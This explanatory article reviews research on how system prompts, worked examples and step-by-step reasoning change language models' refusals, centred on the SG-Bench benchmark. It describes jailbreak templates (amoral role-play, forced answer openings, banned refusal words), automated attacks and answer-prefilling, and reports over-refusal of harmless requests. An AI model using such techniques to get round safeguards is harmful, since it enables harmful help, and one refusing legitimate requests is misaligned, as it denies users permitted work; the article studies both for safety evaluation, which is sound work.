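# How system prompts, examples and step-by-step reasoning change whether language models refuse harmful requests

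## How language models learn to refuse, and how refusal is tested

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and their developers train them to refuse requests for help with violence, fraud and other harm. This learned tendency varies with the text around the request. A model may refuse a harmful question sent on its own but answer it when it follows a set of instructions, a few worked examples or a direction to reason first. Yet most published safety scores come from requests sent on their own. Text that makes a model more careful with harmful requests also tends to make it refuse harmless ones.

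### How training produces refusals

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. The resulting base model can continue almost any document but has had little training in refusing requests. Models learn to refuse mostly in the later stages, called post-training. Many companies keep the details private, so the clearest example is Olmo 3, a family of models that the Allen Institute for AI published along with its training data and intermediate versions. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by three stages of post-training.

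In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model to reproduce good answers to a set of requests. For a harmful request, the good answer is a refusal. Preference optimisation compares two answers to the same request and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse. Olmo 3 uses a common version, direct preference optimisation (DPO). In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a rule or a second model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

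Because every stage of Olmo 3 is public, outsiders can measure how each one affects refusals. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested the 7-billion-parameter versions on SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of several hundred harmful requests. The base model gave harmful help in 39.0% of its answers. In the branch that answers directly, SFT cut that rate to 3.0%, DPO raised it again, and the final model, after reinforcement learning, had a rate of 3.9%. On a second benchmark, AILuminate, the rate was 35.4% for the base model, 4.8% after SFT and 9.8% for the final model. SFT produced nearly all of the reduction, and the later stages, which also train skills such as following instructions and answering concisely, reversed a little of it. The base model's score probably makes it look safer than it is, because an off-topic answer counts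 as safe.

Some developers have moved away from training models to either comply fully or refuse. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a reward that penalises unsafe answers in proportion to their severity and gives credit for safe help, including partial answers and redirections. OpenAI used this method for GPT-5. Partial answers are hard to classify in a test whose only labels are "refused" and "complied".

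### How a chat becomes one sequence of tokens

A chat window looks like an exchange between separate speakers, but the model receives a single sequence of tokens. As *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) sets out formally, the model draws each new token from a probability distribution that depends on all the tokens before it. A chat template is the recipe for building that sequence. It puts the developer's instructions first, then any examples, then the user's request, and it marks the boundaries with control tokens, special symbols that show where a turn starts and whose turn it is. The last piece of the template opens the assistant's turn, and the answer is whatever the model writes next. If *s* stands for the developer's instructions, *e* for the examples, *x* for the request and *y* for the answer, then

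p(*y* | *s*, *e*, *x*) = ∏ₜ p(*y*ₜ | *s*, *e*, *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁).

A refusal is one possible *y*, so its probability can change with *s* or *e* even when *x* stays the same.

The control tokens alone affect how often models answer harmful requests. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, tested three small chat models on HarmBench, another benchmark of harmful requests, with and without the template, keeping the wording of each request the same. Without the template, the share of requests that drew harmful answers rose from 12.2% to 35.4% for Llama-3.2-3B, from 11.6% to 17.8% for Gemma-2-2B and from 17.7% to 33.9% for Qwen2.5-3B. When the researchers kept the template but removed the markers for user and assistant, Qwen's rate reached 48.8%, higher than with no template. These models have only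 two to three billion parameters, and larger ones may be less affected.

### Three ways of changing the context

A **system prompt** is the instructions that a developer or deployer places before the user's message. A role-oriented prompt describes what the model is, such as a safe and helpful assistant, while a task-oriented prompt describes what it must do, such as give only safe answers. Real prompts often mix the two. One in *Think Before Refusal* (2025) begins "You are a helpful, respectful and honest assistant" and then asks for helpful and safe answers.

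**Few-shot demonstrations** are example requests and responses placed before the real request. They don't change the model's weights, but the model tends to continue their pattern, whether that is refusing or answering.

**Chain-of-thought prompting** adds an instruction to reason step by step before answering. *Think Before Refusal* adds this sentence to its system prompt: "Please explain the instruction or question step by step first then answer it." The meaning of such an instruction may matter less than how its words were used in the training data. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in part of Olmo 3's training text. The resulting model solved 17% of a set of maths problems when told to "think duck duck goose" and 15% when told to think step by step.

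Chain-of-thought prompting differs from **reasoning mode**, a built-in setting in which a model writes a reasoning trace before its answer because it was trained to. Chain-of-thought prompting only adds a step-by-step instruction to the prompt, which anyone can do whether or not the model has a reasoning mode. Olmo 3 comes in a Think version that writes traces and an Instruct version that doesn't, while some other models have a switch that turns reasoning mode on or off. Researchers also study the traces themselves. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026), for example, examines how the decision to refuse emerges in them.

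System prompts, examples and requests for reasoning all appear in ordinary use. A **jailbreak template** is fixed wording that someone wraps around a harmful request to get an answer. A **plain request** is a harmful request with no system prompt, examples or reasoning instruction. Many benchmarks also include jailbreak templates, and those results belong in a separate column from the results for plain requests.

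### Compliance and over-refusal

To score a model, researchers send it a list of harmful requests and pass its responses to a judge, usually another language model or a classifier, which labels each response as safe, unsafe or a refusal. The **compliance rate** is the share of harmful requests that the model answers. Researchers also call it the attack success rate, the unsafe rate or the failure rate, though the definitions differ slightly. The **over-refusal rate** is the share of harmless requests, from a separate list, that the model refuses.

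Suppose a tester sends a model 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests, first without a system prompt and then with a strict one. The figures below are invented for illustration.

| Setting | Harmful requests answered | Compliance rate | Harmless requests refused | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 80 | 8% | 30 | 3% |
| Strict system prompt | 20 | 2% | 250 | 25% |
| A model that refuses everything | 0 | 0% | 1,000 | 100% |

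The strict prompt stopped 60 harmful answers but also 220 harmless ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on how bad the harmful answers are and how often each kind of request arrives in practice. Measuring only compliance with harmful requests would miss the lost harmless answers, so the strict prompt would look like a clear improvement and the useless model would look best.

Training involves the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three base models to refuse, using several methods on each. They tested the models on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests that they mostly reworded as attacks. SFT cut Llama-3.1-8B's compliance rate on this set from 65.5% to 34.3% but raised its over-refusal rate from 6.0% to 59.6%. For Gemma-2-9B, a preference method brought compliance down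 to 0.0% with 31.6% over-refusal, while SFT on examples with written-out safety reasoning gave 7.9% compliance and 0.8% over-refusal. On WildJailbreak, another collection of attacks, the reasoning-trained Gemma complied with 38.6% of requests, compared with 3.4% for the preference-trained one.

The over-refusal figures in that comparison come from XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts worded to resemble unsafe ones and 200 that are unsafe. OR-Bench has 80,000 machine-written prompts for the same purpose. Both tests use safe prompts designed to trigger mistaken refusals, so a 30% over-refusal rate on either does not mean that a model refuses 30% of ordinary requests.

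### Why harmless requests get refused

Over-refusal often happens when a legitimate task involves unpleasant material. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, give examples such as translating a sentence about a dangerous chemical or labelling the sentiment of a violent one. The model reacts to the content of the sentence instead of the task the user has set.

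One cause lies in the training examples, because harmful requests also contain harmless wording. For example, a request for help with a deceptive advertisement may also mention making a video and begin with "can you help me". Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* that SFT teaches models to associate all of this wording with refusal, and they call the harmless parts refusal triggers. To test the idea, they used GPT-4o to remove the harmful intent from the training requests. Before safety training, a Llama 3 model with its refusals largely removed refused 3.6% of these harmless requests. After training on a mixture of refusals and ordinary helpful answers, it refused 71.4%. It refused less often when the requests were reworded to be less like the training text, with the rate falling as low as 45.4%.

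Training the model to answer 248 of the cleaned-up requests, instead of using about 22,000 general-purpose examples, cut its refusals of primary-school maths problems from 95.8% to 1.0%, but raised its compliance with harmful requests on SORRY-Bench from 1.4% to 8.0%. The baseline was poor, and a carefully trained commercial model would have less over-refusal to fix. Still, it is common for compliance with harmful requests to rise when refusals of harmless ones fall.

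The standard apology may contribute to false refusals. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) splits the answers used in safety training into the statement of refusal and the explanation that follows, and finds that the statement is a substantial cause of false refusals.

### Safety training covers fewer kinds of input

Researchers have two main explanations for why context changes refusals, and *Jailbroken* (2023), by Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt, describes both. The first is mismatched generalisation, a term the paper introduced for the gap between the inputs a model can handle and the inputs its safety training covered. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) describes the same mismatch, saying that general abilities come from extensive data, while safety training uses relatively little and tends to overfit to the patterns in it. The second explanation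 is competing objectives, since training rewards both helpfulness and safety, and the two can conflict.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reuses Olmo 3's recipe, lists 2.1 million SFT examples and 150,000 preference pairs, compared with trillions of tokens in pretraining. CoCoNot, one of the safety datasets, supplies 10,957 of the SFT examples, or about half a percent. Modest amounts of safety data are evidently enough for standard harmful requests, given how far SFT lowered Olmo's unsafe rate. But a harmful request that follows five worked examples is a different kind of input, and pretraining has trained the model extensively to continue patterns. Counting examples can't prove that the gap between safety training and pretraining causes any particular failure. Testing that requires holding the request fixed and varying the context.

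### Refusal depends on how the answer begins

The other explanation concerns the few tokens on either side of the point where the answer starts. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with one of two stock phrases in 96.1% of its responses to 330 harmful requests. The base version gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time, but when the researchers started its answers with a stock refusal, that share fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. Because a base model can already continue a refusal once it has been started, safety training can take a shortcut and change only the first few words. Consistent with this, Qi and colleagues found that the chat and base models differed most at the first few tokens.

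Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, explain why training takes the shortcut of mostly changing a refusal's opening tokens. Suppose that after some point in a refusal the base model gives every correct next token a probability above 1 − ε. Training adjusts the weights in proportion to a gradient, which measures how much a small change in the weights would alter the prediction. At those later positions the gradient is smaller than *C*√(2ε), where *C* is a constant that limits how strongly the weights affect the model's raw scores. This bound shrinks as ε does, so the later tokens change the weights little. In the researchers' measurements, the probabilities rose steeply but levelled off well below 1, so the result describes a tendency.

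Small changes to the opening of an answer can greatly change how often a model gives harmful answers. Wang and colleagues fixed the first tokens of the Olmo 3 base model's answers to XSTest requests and let the model continue. Two openings with the same word but different punctuation and spacing produced harmful answers to 42.4% and 0.2% of the unsafe requests. An apologetic opening led the model to refuse both safe and unsafe requests.

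The model's internal state just before the first word of its answer also matters. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) locates the refusal decision at the control token where the template ends and the answer begins. In Olmo 3, the pattern of internal activity that signals a coming refusal had little in common with its nearest counterpart in the base model (cosine similarity 0.155, where 1 means the same direction). Post-training largely created this pattern, whereas representations of moral content already existed by the end of pretraining. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) likewise finds a strong internal signal of harmfulness at the tokens that open the assistant's turn.

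The most extensive evidence comes from Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. Extra training on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. The researchers tested whether such a model has lost the distinction between harmful and harmless requests or merely refuses less. They fitted probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input, to eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They then applied the probes unchanged to 138 further-trained versions. In 84 of these versions, compliance with harmful requests had risen by at least 10 percentage points.

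The probes worked as well as before at the last token of the request in every version, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests, but not at the last token of the template, just before the answer. Cao and colleagues measured separation as the distance between the average scores of harmful and harmless requests, divided by the spread of the scores. Versions with weakened refusals kept a median of 38% of the original separation at the last template token, while versions that still refused kept 87%. The more compliance had risen, the less separation remained (a rank correlation of −0.87). It appears that the information that a request is harmful was still present in these models but had less influence on the state from which the answer starts.

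That last step is an inference. A probe shows what information is present, and Cao and colleagues make no claim about what the model uses or about causation. Their harmful and harmless requests also came from different sources, which made them easier for the probes to separate. On unfamiliar sources, the weakened versions kept 84% of the separation at the request and 46% at the template's end. The experiment also changed the models' weights, whereas a system prompt or a set of examples changes only the input. It does establish that refusals can weaken while the model still represents the difference between harmful and harmless requests, so a prompt need not disguise a harmful request to get it answered.

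The same probes help explain over-refusal. In the original chat models, the probe at the template's last token flagged 47% to 83% of harmless OR-Bench prompts written to look harmful. The probe at the request's last token flagged 1% to 6% of them, but it caught only 27% to 51% of harmful requests from unfamiliar sources. Activity just before the answer seems to reflect how likely the model is to refuse more than how harmful the request is.

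### Why benchmarks use plain requests

Although context matters this much, tests leave it out for practical reasons. Each answer takes computing time to generate and more to judge. JailbreakBench already includes only 100 harmful behaviours so that evaluations run faster. A list of 450 requests needs 450 answers, but testing it with every combination of four system prompts, three sets of examples and two reasoning settings needs 10,800, before anyone repeats a run to check for chance.

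Plain requests also make models comparable, because every model receives the same words and nobody has to decide which system prompt is fair to all. Other laboratories can repeat the test without knowing a company's private instructions. Latif and colleagues, who evaluate without a safety prompt, also argue that developers of open models cannot count on users to add one.

These are good reasons to start with plain requests, but the resulting compliance rate describes only the context in which *s* and *e* are empty, and deployed assistants seldom work in that context. The SG-Bench benchmark tests thirteen models with all three prompting techniques and measures how much the rate changes when *s* and *e* are filled in.

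## Thirteen models tested with all three techniques: SG-Bench

In October 2024, three researchers at Peking University published *SG-Bench* (Mou, Zhang and Ye, 2024), a safety benchmark that includes system prompts, examples and step-by-step reasoning. It tests whether a model that refuses direct harmful requests stays safe when the surrounding text or the task changes. The researchers tested GPT-4-turbo, GPT-3.5-turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and ten open models of 6 to 14 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen, ChatGLM and InternLM families. All thirteen models date from 2023 and 2024, so their failure rates are not estimates for current assistants.

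### The requests and the four tasks

The benchmark starts with 1,442 requests from four public collections: 520 from AdvBench, 428 from Beaver-eval, 250 from SaladBench and 244 from HarmfulQA. Malicious use, such as fraud and cyberattacks, accounts for 573 of them and dangerous information for 322. The rest cover toxic content, stereotyping, misinformation and privacy. Mou and colleagues noticed that some requests in HarmfulQA and Beaver-eval weren't harmful, so they ran both collections through Llama Guard, a 7-billion-parameter safety classifier, and dropped the requests it rated safe. On a sample of 300 requests, its ratings matched those of human annotators 93.92% of the time.

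Some harmless requests remain. The paper's representative examples include a question about popular sex toys and another about why some people believe COVID-19 is a hoax despite the evidence, both of which a sensible assistant would answer.

Each request appears in four test sets. Three of these also come in versions with added prompts, which makes seven extended sets.

| Test set | What the model has to do | Items | Extended versions |
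|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | Answer the request | 1,442 | None |
| Jailbreak templates | Answer the request inside each of six templates | 8,652 | Task-oriented prompt; role-oriented prompt; examples |
| Multiple choice | Pick the better of two answers to the request | 1,442 | Examples; chain-of-thought |
| Safety judgments | Label an answer safe or unsafe | 2,884 | Examples; chain-of-thought |

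Two of the six templates give the model an amoral character to play. A third sets the opening words of the answer, a fourth forbids words commonly used in refusals, and the other two hide the request among harmless writing tasks.

The multiple-choice and judgment tests required a harmless and a harmful answer to every request. GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the harmless answers, most of which were refusals. For the harmful ones, the researchers wrote a compliant first sentence by hand and had text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, continue from it. This method relies on the same sensitivity to an answer's opening words that Qi and colleagues measured in Llama 2.

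The score in every set is a failure rate. For written answers, this is the compliance rate, as judged by Llama Guard. Llama Guard also screened many of the requests, so a type of harm it tends to miss could be absent from the requests and go unnoticed in the answers. In the other two sets, a script searches the output for the chosen label and compares it with the answer key. SG-Bench has no separate set of harmless requests, so it hardly measures over-refusal.

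### Plain requests and jailbreak templates

None of the three proprietary models gave a harmful answer to plain requests, and Mistral-7B, the worst open model, failed on only 2.70% of them. For requests inside the templates, GPT-4-turbo failed on 13.56% and GPT-3.5-turbo on 23.58%, but Claude 3 Haiku gave only about two harmful answers out of 8,652. The table gives failure rates in per cent for nine of the thirteen models. Its last three columns give the rates when the researchers used a prompt in addition to the template.

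| Model | Plain requests | Templates | Templates + task prompt | Templates + role prompt | Templates + role prompt and examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.00 | 13.56 | 7.22 | 6.57 | 5.54 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.00 | 23.58 | 14.86 | 15.97 | 14.77 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2.08 | 7.37 | 9.78 | 4.85 | 6.32 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.28 | 11.75 | 10.48 | 4.04 | 10.58 |
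| Mistral-7B | 2.70 | 47.07 | 43.88 | 26.40 | 43.01 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 0.07 | 39.55 | 36.35 | 18.63 | 36.11 |
| InternLM2-7B | 0.69 | 26.93 | 30.28 | 12.49 | 26.01 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.42 | 26.88 | 30.84 | 22.32 | 22.58 |

A score of zero still leaves room for a small failure rate. If a model fails on a fraction *p* of requests, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent requests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% with *n* = 1,442 gives

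*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/1442) ≈ 0.0021.

The true rate is therefore below about 0.2%, with 95% confidence. GPT-4-turbo's rate inside the templates was about 65 times higher. These results are compatible because the bound applies only to requests like those in the sample, sent in the same way and scored by the same judge. A tester could lower the bound to 0.02% by sending ten times as many plain requests, but would learn nothing about templates. Even for plain requests, the sample may make the models look safer than they are, because AdvBench, its largest source, had been public since 2023 and developers may have trained on similar requests.

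Scores on plain requests were also almost no help in predicting how the ten open models would rank inside the attack templates. The published figures give a rank correlation of about −0.07 between the two sets of scores. Qwen1.5-14B did best on plain requests, with one failure, but second worst inside the templates, while Llama-3-8B did second worst on plain requests and best inside the templates. When models nearly always refuse, differences of a percentage point or two are a poor basis for choosing between them.

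A template score has a similar problem because it depends on which templates are used. In a supplementary test, Mou and colleagues tried fixed wordings from three automated attack methods, GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR, on two models. Llama-2-7B's failure rate was 2.67% with GCG, 33.29% with AutoDAN and 43.96% with PAIR, compared with 11.75% on the original six templates. Qwen1.5-7B's rates on the same three were 10.11%, 81.38% and 23.82%. Qwen1.5-7B had the higher average, so the researchers conclude that it is more vulnerable, but Llama-2-7B failed nearly twice as often with PAIR.

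The researchers used GPT-3.5-turbo to check whether harmful answers from five models included an ethical or legal reminder. For four of the models, about half of the harmful answers did, and for Qwen1.5-7B about a third. A judge that looked for cautious language could easily have mistaken some of the answers with reminders for refusals.

### What the system prompts and examples did

Adding a role-oriented prompt lowered the failure rate inside the templates for all thirteen models, by a median of 7.6 percentage points. A task-oriented prompt lowered the rate for nine models and raised it for Llama-3-8B, Llama-2-13B, InternLM2-7B and Qwen-7B, with a median reduction of 1.3 points. Only GPT-3.5-turbo had a lower failure rate with the task prompt than with the role prompt.

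Mou and colleagues suggest that models learn during training to associate the words "AI assistant" with human values. That may be right, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the role from the effect of its wording. The extended sets are the same size as the original template set, so each templated request received one version of each kind of prompt. A better-worded task prompt might have closed part of the gap.

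The larger limitation is that the researchers tried none of the three techniques on plain requests. In the notation used earlier, with *s* for the system prompt, *e* for the examples and *x* for the request, SG-Bench measures how a model responds to *x* alone and how it responds to *s* and *e* combined with a version of *x* inside a jailbreak template. It never measures the response to *s* and *e* combined with *x* itself. In a deployed product, a harmful question usually arrives that way, in ordinary words after the developer's instructions. A system prompt can't lower a rate of 0.00%, but ordinary instructions or examples might raise it, and SG-Bench doesn't test whether they do.

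The evidence on examples is harder to interpret. Mou and colleagues took three random examples from Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers, and concluded that such examples make models more vulnerable to jailbreak templates. The relevant results, labelled "RoP + FS", combine a role-oriented prompt with these few-shot demonstrations. Every open model had a higher failure rate with this combination than with the role prompt alone. Mistral-7B's rate rose from 26.40% to 43.01%, which removed most of the role prompt's benefit. The rate fell by about a point for GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo, and it didn't change for Claude 3 Haiku.

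Compared with the templates with no added prompt, combining a role prompt with examples lowered the failure rate for all thirteen models. Mistral-7B's rate, for instance, fell from 47.07% to 43.01%. The results still fit the idea that examples interfere with a role prompt, at least in smaller open models. They can't show that examples do harm by themselves, because the paper reports no results for examples without a system prompt.

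The column may also be mislabelled. For five models, its figures are within 0.25 points of those for the task-oriented prompt: 14.77% and 14.86% for GPT-3.5-turbo, 10.58% and 10.48% for Llama-2-7B, 22.52% and 22.63% for Qwen2-7B, 36.11% and 36.35% for Qwen1.5-14B, and 38.14% and 37.94% for Qwen1.5-7B. For the last two models, the figures for the role prompt alone are about 17 points lower. The researchers may have added the examples to the task-oriented prompt, which would explain the close agreement, but it could also be a coincidence.

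The paper's appendix lists the test set only as "Few-shot Demonstrations", without naming a system prompt, and the instructions that Mou and colleagues published with their code cover only the four basic test sets. At least one label in the paper is inaccurate, because the breakdown of harmful answers by warning gives the task-prompt rates as the overall rates for "Jailbreak Attack". If the examples were added to the task prompt, the conclusion would reverse. Compared with the task prompt alone, the rate fell for ten models, stayed the same for Claude 3 Haiku and rose by 0.1 and 0.2 points for the other two, so the examples would be harmless or mildly protective.

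Mou and colleagues left the result out of the five findings on their conference slides, which may be telling. Later researchers have still cited it, including Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026). Their paper, *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, reuses the 1,442 requests and describes SG-Bench as treating examples as an independent factor. The safest reading is that SG-Bench raised the possibility that harmless examples weaken refusals but did not establish it.

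### Reasoning before choosing or judging

Mou and colleagues tested chain-of-thought prompting only on multiple-choice questions and safety judgments. In their slides, they say it may harm safety "particularly in discrimination tasks", meaning these two, but they have no results for other kinds of task. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a model that reasons first is more likely to write something harmful.

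Within that limit, reasoning before answering usually made the models less accurate. Error rates rose for eleven of the thirteen models on multiple choice and for twelve on judgments. The table shows a selection of the results, again in per cent.

| Model | Multiple choice, direct | Multiple choice, reasoning first | Judgments, direct | Judgments, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 4.30 | 13.87 | 7.66 | 11.71 |
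| GPT-4-turbo | 6.45 | 8.39 | 15.11 | 15.46 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 20.53 | 22.47 | 10.64 | 21.81 |
| Llama-3-8B | 66.08 | 78.43 | 42.96 | 68.17 |
| Llama-2-13B | 31.62 | 47.09 | 32.25 | 44.94 |
| InternLM2-7B | 15.81 | 18.16 | 15.19 | 32.52 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 9.36 | 19.56 | 50.06 | 48.92 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 46.60 | 26.76 | 36.85 | 41.23 |
| Qwen-7B | 52.70 | 34.26 | 39.08 | 40.39 |

The exceptions are large. Errors on multiple choice fell by 18 points for Qwen-7B and 20 for Qwen1.5-7B, while the largest rise was 19 points, for Mistral-7B. Both Qwen models had started near 50%, the rate expected from random guessing between two options, so perhaps reasoning helped them understand the task in the first place. Some of the increases are too small to mean much. GPT-4-turbo's errors on judgments, for example, rose by 0.35 points, or about ten items out of 2,884.

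The researchers suggest that a model may write something harmful while reasoning and that this text then biases its final answer, but they don't test this. Another possibility is that the script that searches for the label finds it less reliably in a long explanation than in a one-word answer. That would inflate the error rate under chain-of-thought prompting even if the model's judgment didn't change.

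The multiple-choice scores are weak measures of safety for other reasons too. The model has to pick the "better" answer, and the prompt doesn't mention harm. A model that can identify the harmful answer may still pick it because it is a fuller reply. And since the correct option is normally a refusal, models also score points for refusing harmless requests that the filter failed to remove.

Declining to choose also counts as an error. Of Llama-2-13B's 31.62% error rate, 13.87 points came from refusals and 17.75 from wrong choices, so it chose wrongly in about 21% of the items it answered. Mou and colleagues describe the two Llama 2 models as "over-aligned", and this is the kind of over-refusal that Maskey and colleagues found in translation and sentiment tasks. Refusals account for much less of the error rate in the other four models in this analysis. Llama-2-7B refused 3.60% of the items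 and got a further 52.64% wrong. Llama-3-8B had the highest error rate, 66.08%, but it was not one of the five models analyzed, so we can't tell how much of that came from refusals.

The prompt for safety judgments is clearer and tells the model to consider discrimination, legality, pornography and privacy. But half the answers in the set are harmful and half are harmless, so a model that called every answer safe, or every answer unsafe, would have an error rate of 50%. ChatGLM3-6B's 50.06% could come from either pattern, because the error rate doesn't distinguish missed harm from false alarms.

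Three hand-written examples reduced errors on judgments for ten of the thirteen models, and ChatGLM3-6B's error rate fell from 50.06% to 14.91%. On multiple choice, the examples helped eight models and hurt five, and GPT-4-turbo's error rate rose from 6.45% to 24.69%. Mou and colleagues write that almost all the models discriminated better with examples, which fits the judgment results far better than the multiple-choice results.

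### Judging harm and refusing it

The main finding of SG-Bench is that models are worse at recognising harmful content than at avoiding it in their own answers. GPT-3.5-turbo never failed on a plain request, but it misjudged 10.64% of the answers in the judgment set and got a fifth of the multiple-choice items wrong. All thirteen models did worse on both sets than on plain requests.

Later experiments suggest the opposite. In *SDGO*, Ding, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave seven models 500 AdvBench requests disguised with ReNeLLM, an automated method for generating jailbreak prompts. They asked each model to respond to the requests and, separately, to classify them as harmful or harmless. Qwen2.5-72B classified all 500 as harmful but resisted only 21%. In a companion study, *Why Not Act on What You Know?*, Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern with a different attack. Llama-3.1-8B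 classified 100% of the disguised requests as harmful but resisted 34%.

The two sets of findings are compatible because they come from different comparisons. SG-Bench compares how well models judge answers with how they respond to plain requests, which the models had learned to refuse almost without fail. The later studies compare how well models judge requests with how they respond to the same requests in disguise. If we compare SG-Bench's judgment scores with its template scores instead, six of the thirteen models made fewer errors when judging than when responding, and seven made more. Which ability looks stronger depends heavily on how hard each test is, and pairing plain requests with a difficult judging task will make almost any model look better at refusing than at recognising harm.

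The size of the gap in the later studies also needs some caution, because all 500 requests in the *SDGO* comparison were harmful. A model that flagged every request would also have scored 100%. The test would need to include similar-looking harmless requests to show that a model can tell the two apart.

In a further test with four kinds of attack, Ding and colleagues counted how often each model's judgment disagreed with its behaviour, and found mismatches in both directions. Qwen2.5-7B recognised the harm but gave a harmful answer anyway in 62% of cases, and missed the harm but still gave a safe answer in another 6%. For Llama-3.1-8B the figures were 21% and 15%. A model can evidently avoid giving a harmful answer without being able to label the request correctly when asked.

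Connecting the two abilities appears to help. In the companion study, the researchers added instructions telling a model to first assess the request for harm and then respond in line with its assessment. Llama-3.1-8B's average failure rate over seven attacks fell from 57% to 1%, counting any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a failure. Its average rating on ordinary instructions fell from 4.56 to 4.44 out of 5. SG-Bench had found that reasoning first made models worse at judging harm, so the benefit probably comes from the instruction to check for harm and act on the result.

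To explore why some models judge better than others, Mou and colleagues examined how four open models represent harmful and harmless answers internally. They measured how widely the answers were scattered within each group and how far apart the two groups' centres were. The ratio of scatter to distance ran from 1.29 in InternLM2-7B, which judged best, to 1.67 in Qwen1.5-7B, which judged worst, and the other two models fell in order between them. This suggests a link between the ratio and how well a model judges, but with only four models a perfect ordering would occur by chance one time in 24.

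### Does attention shift away from the request?

Mou and colleagues attribute most of their results to a shift in the model's attention. They argue that as a prompt gets more complicated, the model attends less to the harmful request and more to the surrounding text, which causes its safety training to fail.

Their evidence comes from a method called attention by gradient. Despite the name, it doesn't use the attention weights inside the network. It takes a target answer *y* and asks how sensitive the model's error in predicting *y*, written *L*, is to each word of the prompt. If *g*(*w*) is the sum of the gradients ∂*L*/∂*t* over the tokens *t* that make up the word *w*, then the word's score is

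score(*w*) = (‖*g*(*w*)‖ − min) / (max − min),

where the minimum and maximum are over all the words in that prompt. The most influential word scores 1 and the least influential scores 0. The researchers applied this to Llama-2-7B, using Claude 3's answers to the plain requests as the targets. For a plain request about making a weapon, the highest scores fell on the words for "write" and "tutorial". Once a jailbreak template surrounded the request, the scores on the request became more diffuse and the template's words scored higher.

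Part of that change could come from the scoring. Suppose the strongest word in a plain request has a gradient of size 4 and the weakest has one near 0, so the strongest scores 1. If a template then adds a word with a gradient of size 10, the original word's score drops to about 0.4, even if its own influence hasn't changed. Longer prompts are more likely to contain such a word, so the request can seem to lose influence just because text was added around it.

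The scores also don't show what led Llama-2-7B to write harmful answers. They show which words affect the probability of the target replies, which Claude 3 wrote and which were almost always safe.

Role-oriented prompts lowered the failure rate for all thirteen models, although by the same argument they should raise it, since they add text that draws attention away from the request just as a template does. The content of the added text clearly matters, and distraction by itself doesn't explain why some additions help. Mou and colleagues could have compared the scores for prompts that produced harmful answers with the scores for equally long prompts that didn't. They present a visualisation of selected prompts from one model, and state on their slides that the shift results in "the failure of safety measures".

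Cao and colleagues made a closer comparison of this kind when they studied models whose refusals had weakened after further training. Within a single model, the harmful requests it answered were those whose internal representation, just before the answer began, had moved furthest toward the harmless side. This links the internal change to behaviour on individual requests, which SG-Bench doesn't do, though the link is still a correlation.

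Ding and colleagues' *Why Not Act on What You Know?* provides some independent support for a role for attention. It found that models attend more to the harmful content of a request when judging it than when answering it. But the two tasks also use different instructions, which could change both the attention and the behaviour without one causing the other. A direct test would keep the prompt fixed, raise or lower the weight the network gives to the words of the request, and check whether refusals rise and fall with it.

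## Refusal policies and job descriptions in the system prompt

SG-Bench left open how a system prompt affects plain requests. Two more recent cases bear on this. xAI, which makes the Grok models, put a written refusal policy in the system prompt to make its model refuse more. Switzerland's highest court needs a model that refuses less, because its staff translate and summarise accounts of violent and sexual crimes. Researchers tested whether describing that work in the system prompt would reduce refusals.

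### Grok 4's written refusal policy

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) describes a refusal policy, written as a task-oriented prompt, under which the model should decline requests that show a clear intent to cause severe, imminent harm to others, such as violent crime, child sexual exploitation, fraud and hacking. xAI tested the model on several thousand harmful requests in a handful of languages and had another model judge the answers. It then repeated the test with jailbreaks placed in either the user's message or the system prompt.

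Grok 4 answered 0% of the harmful requests sent without a jailbreak, 0% with a jailbreak in the user's message and 1% with one in the system prompt. The published rates are fractions rounded to two decimal places, so 0% could mean almost five answers per thousand requests.

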